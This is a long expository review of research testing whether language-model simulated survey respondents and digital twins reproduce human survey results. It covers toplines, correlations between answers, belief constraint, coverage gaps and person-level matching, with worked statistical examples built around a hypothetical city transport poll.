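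Verasight's first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), found average errors ranging from 4 points for the best model to 23 for the worst. The simulation with GPT-4o-mini missed Trump's approval by about 4 points, put the wrong side ahead on a question about relaxing local zoning rules to build more homes, and almost never answered "don't know".

The next report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns), switched to GPT-5 and gave it more information about each of 1,500 respondents, including whether they had voted in past elections and what they thought of Trump's tariffs. The estimate of the vote for Congress improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimates for a question on immigration stayed badly wrong whatever the researchers changed.

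By June 2026 the error on Trump's approval had fallen from about four points to 2.1. Newer models may not explain the improvement, because the researchers had also changed almost everything else, including how they built the sample and how they asked for answers. Comparisons within the June study are more informative about the effect of the model. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, did about equally well overall. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude barely changed the error, which suggests that the two companies' models make similar mistakes.

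Changing the prompt had more effect. Telling the model to reason through each person's party, past vote and background before answering cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. The prompt also listed how often people say "don't know", from 2–5% on presidential approval to 18–35% on obscure policies. Part of the simulation's accuracy therefore came from what the pollsters already knew about surveys, and someone simulating an unfamiliar population wouldn't have those figures.

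Adding current news made the results worse on most questions. The simulated respondents treated the news summary, and the national estimate that came with it, as a guide to their own opinions, so their answers converged. Real voters follow the news unevenly, and many wouldn't have seen the story.

### Why party differences shrank

Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups, but those in Verasight's June study understated differences between the political parties. Simulated Republicans were not conservative enough, and simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. Answers were off by an average of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The overall average error was lower, at 6.6 points, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

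One likely reason is that Verasight asked for probabilities rather than a single answer per person. A Republican with a 70% chance of supporting a policy therefore counted as 0.7 of a supporter, not a full one.

That explains why the gap was not exaggerated, and the predicted political views could explain why it was too small. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each using a person's demographics and location. If they drew each answer independently, some simulated Republicans would have ended up with a Democratic vote or liberal views.

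Suppose that 90% of real Republicans and 10% of real Democrats support a policy, and that a quarter of the simulated people in each party have political details that fit the other party. If the model answers according to those details, support is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% among simulated Republicans and 30% among simulated Democrats. With equal numbers in each party, overall support is still the correct 50%, so a check of the topline alone would miss the error.

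The results by race fit this explanation. Errors for racial groups averaged about 7.5 points, well below those for parties. Morris and colleagues were puzzled that the model made Democrats too moderate without doing the same to other groups that lean heavily Democratic, such as Black voters. Mismatched political details would produce this difference, because race came directly from census records and was not guessed.

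### The order of facts in a prompt

Toplines can also depend on choices that survey researchers would consider trivial. Political scientists gave a model the same facts about each respondent, in the same words, and found that changing only the order of the facts could move toplines by ten points or more. The simulations were also much worse for uncommon combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, which undercuts the hope that models might stand in for people whom pollsters struggle to reach.

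An effect of that size makes a single close match hard to interpret. Suppose a company tries ten orders and gets support for the rush-hour charge anywhere from 40% to 52%. If support in a real poll is 45%, one of the ten will probably be close, and the company could publish that version in good faith as its best prompt. But it would have no reason to expect the same order to come closest on a new question. By running several orders and reporting the full range, the company could at least show the client how much the result depends on the order.

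Human surveys have order effects too, and pollsters handle them by randomising the order of questions or answers. This works because each respondent sees one version and the differences average out across the sample. Randomising the order of facts across personas would also average over the effect in a simulation, but the result could still be biased.

### Outside the United States

American respondents may be the easiest to simulate, since models train on so much American text. *Synthetic Participants in Behavioural Scientific Research*, a dissertation from the London School of Economics, compared 600 real participants in the United States and Egypt with 18 simulated datasets, which covered both countries, three models (GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Sonnet 4) and three levels of prompt detail. The simulations reproduced the overall pattern of approval, but did less well on single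 questions and poorly on individuals. They matched the Egyptian participants considerably less well than the American ones. Results varied notably between models but little with the amount of detail in the prompt.

Naming the country in the prompt can help a lot. C. Wang (2026) compared average answers in different countries with simulated averages. Without a country label, the median correlation was −0.03, so the simulation did not predict which countries would score higher. With the label, it rose to 0.52. Age, sex and similar details are evidently little help in predicting how countries differ, and the model can only use its information about Chile or Egypt if the prompt mentions the country.

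A correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation between countries unexplained, because the explained share is the square of the correlation (0.52² = 0.27). The averages could also be wrong, since the correlation would be the same if every country's average were 20 points too high.

Some results from outside the United States look much stronger. Researchers generated almost 190,000 simulated profiles, compared them with a Chilean probability survey, and reported accuracy above 90% on questions about trust. That accuracy is more impressive if Chileans are divided on those questions. If 90% of respondents distrust an institution, a model that answers "distrust" for everyone is right 90% of the time without using the persona. On an evenly divided question, the same strategy would be right half the time. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the score from always guessing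 the most common answer.

### Averages, individuals and questions nobody has asked

If a simulation repeatedly matches human toplines on one kind of question, that is good evidence that it can estimate similar toplines for the same population. The evidence is only as good as the human survey, though. Verasight's measure of chance error covers the luck of who ends up in a sample, and would miss any fault that runs through its whole panel. Pew Research Center points out that even some polls with random samples have been far off in recent elections because pollsters weighted them badly. Votes provide an outside check, which Verasight used in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

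A simulation can come close to a survey's topline and still be wrong about many individuals. In Verasight's first study, the simulation was only about four points off on Trump's approval, but it counted roughly 20% of the people who disapproved as approvers. Suppose that 60% of a sample disapproves and 40% approves. Counting a fifth of the disapprovers as approvers adds 12 points to approval. For approval to end up only four points too high, the model must also count eight points' worth of approvers as disapprovers, so it is wrong about 20% of the sample. Those errors would matter to a campaign choosing which voters to contact, but the published comparison would show only the four-point difference.

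Comparing questions one at a time also can't establish whether each simulated person holds a believable combination of views, which requires correlations between questions.

Past accuracy is a weak guide to how well a model will predict answers to a question that nobody has put to people. In the January study, one model with one style of prompt was off by 2.5 points on one question and 33 on another. A client who knew that its average error was 14.5 points still couldn't tell how large the error would be on a new question. Checking would mean running a human survey, the expense the client hoped to avoid. Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, needed answers from 420 Silicon Valley developers before they could judge how well five models imitated them. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a model on fresh survey answers might reduce the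 error, but for new events that would also require surveying people first.

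## Comparisons of how answers to different questions fit together

A simulation can match the overall results on every question and still get wrong how people's answers to different questions fit together. Suppose a survey asks people in the invented city about the rush-hour charge and new bus lanes.

| | Real residents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Support both | 30% | 45% |
| Support only the charge | 15% | 0% |
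| Support only the bus lanes | 20% | 5% |
| Support neither | 35% | 50% |
| Topline for the charge | 45% | 45% |
| Topline for the bus lanes | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The simulation matches the overall level of support for each measure exactly, but 35% of real residents want one measure without the other, compared with 5% of simulated residents. A council that relied on the simulation would think almost nobody wanted a compromise.

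This kind of error spoils any analysis that uses two answers at once. A regression, which estimates how much one answer changes with another, would exaggerate the link between supporting the bus lanes and supporting the charge. Real residents who support the bus lanes are 30 points more likely to support the charge than those who don't (60% against 30%), but in the simulation the gap is 90 points (90% against 0%). Segmentation, which sorts customers into types by their answers, would show two opposing camps and miss the one-third of residents who belong to neither.

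This problem also affects how psychologists build questionnaires. They measure a trait such as extraversion with several statements, and keep the ones whose answers rise and fall together. If nearly all simulated answers rise and fall together, a bad statement looks as useful as a good one. In *Not Yet*, Wang, Zou and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 fill in two personality questionnaires. The models reproduced broad patterns well but did worse on individual statements, which psychologists have to choose between when they build a questionnaire.

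### How tightly opinions go together

Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on others. In 1964, Philip Converse argued that constraint is weak among most citizens and strong mainly among those who follow politics closely.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American academic survey, on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint in two ways. The first is the share of all variation that lies along the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of answers that differs most from person to person. If a single left–right score determined everyone's answers, the share would be 100%. For k questions that all correlate at r, it is

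(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For the two questions in the table, the share is 65% for real residents and 95% for simulated ones. With 52 questions, raising every correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the share from 12% to 31%.

The second measure, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the table of correlations. The determinant is 1 when no answer helps to predict another, and 0 when at least one answer follows exactly from the rest. For two questions with correlation r, it is 1 − r², which gives 0.91 for the real residents and 0.19 for the simulated ones. This measure also detects separate clusters of closely linked questions, which a measure based on a single main dimension can miss.

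Simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than people did. Barrie and Cerina then removed the part of each correlation that the persona's traits could explain, which reduced constraint far more for the models than for people. Simulated opinions therefore correlated largely because they all followed from the same short description. For example, a model that made every renter support both transport measures and every owner oppose both would produce a perfect correlation across the city, even though renters would not differ among themselves. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed secondary ones.

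*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured the excess in three American surveys, using personas that gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Simulated opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's opinions, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, queried in October 2026. However, that model gave all its answers in a single reply, which makes consistency easier than answering each question separately, as the two smaller models did.

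Adjusting simulated answers to match the human percentages on each question doesn't fix the correlations between questions. After Bang and colleagues did this for every question in one survey, correlations between unrelated subjects were still 1.5 and 2.4 times the human level.

### Why more randomness is a false remedy

Researchers can weaken the correlations by raising the temperature or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, but this mostly makes each simulated person less consistent. A question's reliability is the correlation between the answers people give when asked it twice. If two questions are equally reliable, the correlation between their answers is the correlation between people's stable opinions multiplied by that reliability. With a reliability of one third, a correlation of 0.9 between stable opinions would become a correlation of 0.3 between answers. The simulation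 would then match the real residents' correlation, but its respondents would often contradict themselves when asked again.

Bang and colleagues found that, with the usual remedies, the open model Qwen3.8-27B was 33% to 59% as reliable as people were over ten days. A company that used it to simulate surveying the same panel twice would see about double the real change in opinion.

Their alternative gives each persona stable differences from others in its party. They assign it a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which it departs from the party line. Personas with less interest in politics depart on more issues. They then adjust the answers to match human results for each party. At equal reliability, this method produced the smallest correlation errors in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. The errors were still larger than those between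 two human samples, and GPT-6.1 Sol improved only partly.

Models may capture more of the connections between people's answers than simulated samples suggest. Psychologists found that GPT-4o could predict a person's attitude on one subject from their attitudes on others, even when the subjects were dissimilar.

### Philosophers and music listeners

Language models simulate professional philosophers inaccurately, even though philosophers publish their views and try to make them consistent. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked for the philosophers' positions on 100 questions. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. The models also linked positions too strongly across subjects, partly because they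 assumed that specialists in the same field agree.

The finding about variety is better supported than the one about correlations, because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions. If they had skipped questions at random, about ten of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair, too few to estimate a correlation well. Training Llama 3.1 8B on philosophers' answers brought its correlations closer to the human ones but reduced the average variance of its answers from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the philosophers' 0.062.

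In cultural taste, the pattern of the correlations was wrong as well. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to create 60 simulated versions of each of 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey, and asked which of 17 kinds of music each version liked. The simulated respondents liked too many kinds, and the correlations between their tastes were badly distorted. The models also reproduced outdated associations between taste and social class, and exaggerated those with gender and race. A streaming service could not correct such a sample by shrinking every correlation by the same amount, because it would still be wrong about which listeners to offer blues or opera.

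### Three tests from psychology

Psychologists have standard checks for whether a questionnaire measures what they intend.

**Internal reliability** is the degree to which statements about the same trait receive similar answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is about 0.68 for five statements with an average correlation of 0.3, and about 0.88 if the average correlation is 0.6. A simulation that exaggerates correlations can therefore make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is.

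**Factor structure** is the way statements group together. A questionnaire on work engagement might treat energy, dedication and absorption as separate, and factor analysis tests whether the answers form those three groups.

**Mediation** means that one thing affects another through a third. For example, employees who welcome change at work may be more engaged, and engaged employees may perform better. The indirect effect is the product of the two steps. If all three are measured in standard deviations, and a rise of 1 in attitudes toward change goes with a rise of 0.42 in engagement, and a rise of 1 in engagement goes with a rise of 0.39 in performance, the indirect effect is 0.42 × 0.39 ≈ 0.16.

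Those figures are for 263 Lithuanian employees, whose answers *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) used to test 37 language models. The answers come from one small sample, and Šarkauskaitė collected them at an unusual time, during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown in spring 2020. Each model received 11 facts about each of 100 employees and responded to 68 statements as that person.

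Alpha was higher for the models than for the employees in 79% of comparisons. The models' answers failed a standard test for telling two traits apart on an average of 67% of pairs, compared with 33% for the employees' answers. The indirect effect was positive, as it should be, in all but one model, but the median was 0.42, compared with 0.16 among the employees. The median model also produced two significant indirect effects on seven other chains where the employees showed none. A researcher looking for causes in simulated data could easily report one of these as a discovery.

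Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a regression to each simulated sample and used it to predict real employees' performance ratings. For 20 of the 37 models, the predictions were less accurate than assigning every employee the average rating. For four models, they were about as accurate as predictions from a regression fitted to real employees.

Each model received a score from 0 to 1 that combined answer distributions, correlations, alpha, mediation and group differences. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. Averaging the answers of all 37 models scored only 0.56, lower than any single model, because averaging removed differences between people.

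A Gaussian copula scored 0.82. This statistical model generates invented respondents, matching how often real people choose each answer and how strongly each pair of answers goes together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to the 163 employees whom the language models were not simulating, so the fitting used none of the answers from the 100 simulated employees.

### Models that return only probabilities

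In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the same employees to test 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. Averaged over respondents, the probabilities came fairly close to the distributions of human answers. But correlations and regressions require an answer from each respondent, and turning the probabilities into answers created a trade-off.

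Drawing each answer separately at random reproduces the distributions well but loses much of the correlation between answers to different questions. Suppose a model gives a resident a 50% chance of supporting the charge and a 50% chance of supporting the bus lanes. Separate draws produce all four combinations equally often, even if half of such residents really support both and the other half neither. The score for matching the human pattern of correlations fell for all 14 models, and by more than half for seven. Rounding each person's average answer to the nearest point on the scale kept more of the pattern but matched the distributions less well.

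The text-writing models had the opposite fault, with a median correlation between statements of 0.36, against 0.22 among the employees. The decision models came closer, at 0.28, but mainly because some simulated employees were more positive than others about nearly everything. Thirteen of the 14 models separated the traits less clearly than people did.

The study covered 47 text-writing models, including 11 released after the first audit. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. It did not score higher by that margin in any line. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest score, 0.51.

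However, the combined score doesn't reliably rank the highest scorers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used only the 100 employees as the benchmark, other groups of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average and the best language model scored 0.84. Mediation and group differences vary so much between samples of this size that a model can outscore real people by chance. On answer distributions alone, the real employees scored 0.99 and no language model exceeded 0.90. A seller who published only the combined score could claim to have beaten human respondents.

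### The distance to the nearest simulated person

Correlations describe questions two at a time. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole sets of answers instead, using a measure they call the respondent coverage gap. Kumagae works for the Japanese marketing group Hakuhodo DY. The calculation has five steps:

1. List each respondent's answers to the same 100 questions.
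2. Measure the distance between two respondents as their average difference per question, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers as far apart as possible.
3. For each of 100 real people, find the nearest of 100 simulated respondents.
4. Find the distance within which 95% of the real people have a match.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 using each real person's nearest other real person, and divide the first result by the second.

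If 95% of real people have a simulated match within 0.36 and 95% have a human match within 0.30, the gap is 0.36 ÷ 0.30 = 1.2. A gap of 1 means the simulated sample represents people as well as another human sample would. Using the 95% point instead of the average emphasizes people with unusual combinations of views, whom a simulation is most likely to miss.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, on American data from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies.

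| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Statistical model with two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Six language models, after correcting every topline | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human topline | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

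All six models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately and ignores any connection between opinions. This was partly because their toplines were wrong. After Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the toplines, the models did better than separate draws, so their answers contained some useful information about which views go together. The remaining gap shows that this information was incomplete.

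Models can fail on this measure in two ways. Llama's simulated respondents were close to some real people but left others without a good match, as a sample of typical people would. On the election survey, some of GPT-5.4-nano's respondents gave combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the human sample. Kumagae and Kaneko distinguish these failures by reversing the calculation to measure the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one.

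Larger models and longer prompts helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than separate draws on the election survey, and showing a model all its earlier answers narrowed the gap in every case, but no setting did as well as the copula. Simulating more people was an inefficient way to narrow the gap, because three models still had gaps above 1 with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones.

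The copula had an unfair advantage in this test because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they used for scoring. It also can't produce answers to questions nobody has asked people. But it came close to human coverage using only toplines and pairwise correlations, with no other information about politics or religion. A company that already has suitable survey data can therefore produce more realistic respondents without a language model.

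### Right combinations, wrong people

A model can perfectly match how often each combination of answers occurs in the real survey and still give those answers to the wrong personas. Suppose renters mostly support both the charge and the bus lanes, owners mostly oppose both, and the model swaps the two groups' answers. If the city has equal numbers of renters and owners, the toplines, the correlation and the distances between respondents could stay almost the same, but the results would wrongly show most renters opposing both policies.

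Kumagae and Kaneko reduce this risk by comparing real and simulated people within groups that share up to eight traits, such as women in their thirties. Within a group, the measure still cannot show whether a persona based on one woman gave her answers or those of another woman in the group.

Correlations are also weak evidence of how opinions would change. If supporters of the charge tend to support bus lanes, both views might come from living near a congested road, and a campaign that persuaded people to support the charge might not increase support for bus lanes. A simulation could reproduce the correlation exactly and still be wrong about the campaign's effect.

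## Comparing each simulated answer with the same real person's answer

Researchers use a matched design to check whether a simulation predicts each person's answers correctly. They collect information about one real person, set aside some of that person's answers, and build a digital twin from the rest. They then ask the twin the set-aside questions and compare its answers with the person's.

Interpreting the match rate requires comparing it with the score of a guess that ignores the person, such as the most common answer, and with the test-retest ceiling, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again.

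### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Much of the optimism about digital twins comes from one study. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and their views on society, in interviews that lasted about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

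The original version of the study used GPT-4o. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of individuals, reports that that version's twins reached about 85% of the test-retest ceiling on the General Social Survey, compared with about 70% for simulated respondents built from demographics alone. A 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead and gives the raw match rates behind the ratios below.

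| Basis for the answers | Exact matches | Share of the ceiling | Progress from the common guess to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

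The third column divides each match rate by the ceiling of 79.5%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on this measure. The last column shows how far each method gets from that guess to the ceiling, and the interview twins get halfway. The guess has an advantage over the twins because its most common answers come from the sample itself. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead, its match rate was 56.3% on the 132 questions they could compare.

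A twin can also score above the ceiling. Suppose someone would say "support" nine times out of ten. Two of their answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always said "support" would match 90% of their answers. So even a twin that scores above 100% of the ceiling can miss some answers it could have predicted.

Even so, the interviews clearly helped. Simulations based on demographics beat the common guess by about one point, and those based on interviews beat it by ten. Park and colleagues estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. They had removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

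The interviews did not help predict choices in economic games, in which players decide how much money to share or entrust to others. They evidently reveal more about people's opinions than about how people play these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played a second time.

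Three of the study's leaders later founded Simile, the company that sells digital twins. A fourth author owns shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They have not made the interviews public, so outsiders cannot rebuild the interview twins.

### Nineteen new studies with one panel

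Twin-2K-500 is a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, so outsiders can rebuild the twins based on it. Toubia and colleagues, who created the data set, reported in 2025 that these twins were 72% accurate on held-back questions. That is 88% of the test-retest ceiling, which is how accurately people's own earlier answers match the ones they give when asked again.

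Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in total. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data and measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. Each person's twin, which was GPT-4.1 with that person's full record in the prompt, then completed the same studies.

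Peng and colleagues scored the twins in two ways. Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the person's answer and the twin's as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
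|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, with answers from the model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The full record raised accuracy over demographics by an amount indistinguishable from chance. It did raise the correlation, but at 0.2 the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences among people. (The model's correlation is slightly above zero even with no personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

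Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7 and another rates it at 4. If their twins both answer 3, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they put the two people in the right order. Twins like the second pair would be more useful to a company that wants to contact its most interested customers, but not to one that needs to know how interested each customer is.

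Changing the model or the settings made little difference. Lowering the temperature to zero raised the average correlation to 0.23, the highest of any version, and GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes |
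| Stereotyping | Full-record twins differed from demographics-only twins by 13% of the scale on average, and from the real people by 25% |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views |
| Ideological bias | Twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than people did |
| Excessive rationality | Twins showed near-perfect knowledge on factual questions that people often got wrong |

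The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than it looks, because even excellent twins could resemble demographic forecasts more than they resemble people if the full record added little relevant information. A person's answer contains chance variation that no forecast can predict, and the two kinds of twin use the same model and therefore share its mistakes. Park and colleagues tested for stereotyping more directly by checking whether a twin agreed more often with the person or with a simulation based only on demographics. Twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person more often, by 3.6 percentage points.

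The default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins failed to show it in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a famous published one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result, which would make twins look most human in the studies that researchers already know.

### The average answer as a rival

The accuracy scores don't show how much a twin's success depends on the person and how much on the question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by using the average human answer to each question as the prediction for everyone. They used four public data sets, including Twin-2K-500 and Peng and colleagues' studies, and left the person they were scoring out of each average. The average was more accurate than the language model in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Toubia and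 colleagues' original test, the average reached 92.6% of the ceiling and the twins reached 89.0%.

A twin can contain real information about a person and still do worse than the average. Suppose the twins' average on a question is exactly right. Let s be the spread of their answers as a share of the human spread, and r the correlation between twins and people. If the average answer has a mean squared error of 1, the twins' error is

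1 + s² − 2rs.

The twins therefore do better than the average only if s is less than 2r. In Peng and colleagues' studies at temperature zero, r was about 0.23 and s about 0.63, which gives an error of 1.11. The error is smallest when s equals r, so the twins' answers varied almost three times as much as the best guesses about individuals would. But they varied too little to represent a population. Changing the spread to fix either problem makes the other worse, and only a higher correlation would help with both.

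Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of a person's difference from the average a twin could be expected to predict. Suppose average support for the rush-hour charge is 45 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one resident answers 70 in March and 60 in April. She is 25 points above average the first time and 15 the second, so about 20 points are stable and the rest is noise. If she usually answers 5 points above average on any question, then 5 of the 20 points reflect that general tendency and the other 15 reflect her view of this charge.

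The Twin-2K-500 panel answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which made it possible to separate noise from stable variation. Noise accounted for 39% of the variation around the averages, and general tendencies accounted for 6%. The remaining 55% was stable and specific to the question. GPT-4.1-mini captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers, which the model had not seen, captured 58%. The twins' low scores are therefore not mainly due to people changing their minds.

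Giving the model more information about the person helped only a little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation around the averages when given no information about the person, 2.2% when given demographics and 4.4% when given the full record. If answers in those studies were as stable as in the original panel, the most that any predictor could explain is around 61%. Four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2% and 3.4% with the full record.

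Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers, made individual predictions worse. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, the spread of its answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific variation it captured fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. The twins' answers became more varied without becoming more like those of the people they represented, so a buyer who checked only the spread would have mistaken this for an improvement.

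Another fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation in the 170 experiments it had trained on, but only 0.7% in 40 others. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% in those 40.

### Matching 14,000 Europeans

Suchecki and Florès's matched study, which compares a language model to a judge working from a few cues, covers far more people but gives the model much less information about each person. The study used 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 facts the respondent had reported, including age, country, health, income and the importance of 21 personal values. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

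| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the persona accounts for (1 = all variation among people) | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Correlation with the estimated average for people with the same persona | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Effective dimensions across the 15 questions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The 31 facts account for about a fifth of the differences in people's answers. They produce two to three times as much variation in the simulated answers, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. Unreliable human answers could explain the whole gap only if more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer were noise.

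Over-determination is different from narrowed spread. On whether children should learn obedience, both models' answers varied more than people's, and most of that variation depended on the persona. On interest in politics, the models' answers hardly varied. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas, while 33% of the real respondents gave that answer.

The number of effective dimensions measures how many separate patterns run through a person's answers. For n questions, the formula that Suchecki and Florès use is equivalent to

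n / (1 + (n − 1) × the average squared correlation between questions).

The result would be 15 if the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if all the answers were perfectly correlated. The human result of 9.67 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.20 between two questions, and Gemini's 5.03 corresponds to about 0.38. The models therefore exaggerated the links between opinions, as they did in studies that did not compare each simulated answer with the same person's real answer.

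One reason is that the models relied heavily on whichever personal value sounded most like the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the persona valued nature accounted for 62% of what the persona's details could predict about the answer. For real people it accounted for 25%, less than the country they lived in. The prompt may have increased this reliance by always listing the values last, just before the question. Suchecki and Florès did not test other orders.

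For each question, they identified the three facts that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers and withheld them from 1,000 personas to test what happened without them. One version deleted the three lines, and another kept the labels but replaced the values with "Not Recorded". Comparing the two showed whether any effect came from the missing information or only from the shorter prompt.

In both versions, the variation that the persona accounted for fell by about half, and 53% to 54% of answers changed, compared with about 30% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The 28 remaining facts had more influence on the answers, which partly made up for the loss. In an earlier test that withheld only the most influential fact, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

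Removing information from the personas raised the share that gave the most common answer from 45% to 55%, though one might expect it to make the model's answers less certain and more varied. On life satisfaction, withholding income, health and main activity removed about nine tenths of the variation that the persona had accounted for. A researcher who left out those facts would get almost the same answer from everyone, with no sign that anything was missing. But on whether to admit immigrants of other ethnic groups, the remaining facts produced more variation than the full persona had.

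Repeating the prompt does not reproduce the individual differences that a persona misses. The variation among GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained, and it was random, so it did not reflect how one real person differs from another.

### Why some studies report high scores and others low ones

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate the correlation. Suppose average support is 20 out of 100 for a toll on every road, 50 for new bus lanes and 80 for safer crossings. A model that gives those three numbers for every resident will match most residents' views of which idea is best and which is worst, so the correlation will be high if researchers calculate it across questions for each person. They can't calculate it across people for each question, because the model gives everyone the same answer and doesn't distinguish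 supporters of the toll from opponents.

According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues' original study calculated correlations across questions, while their own study calculated them across people. The revised personality results show how much this difference can matter. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' personality scores, but its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if it had given everyone the sample average.

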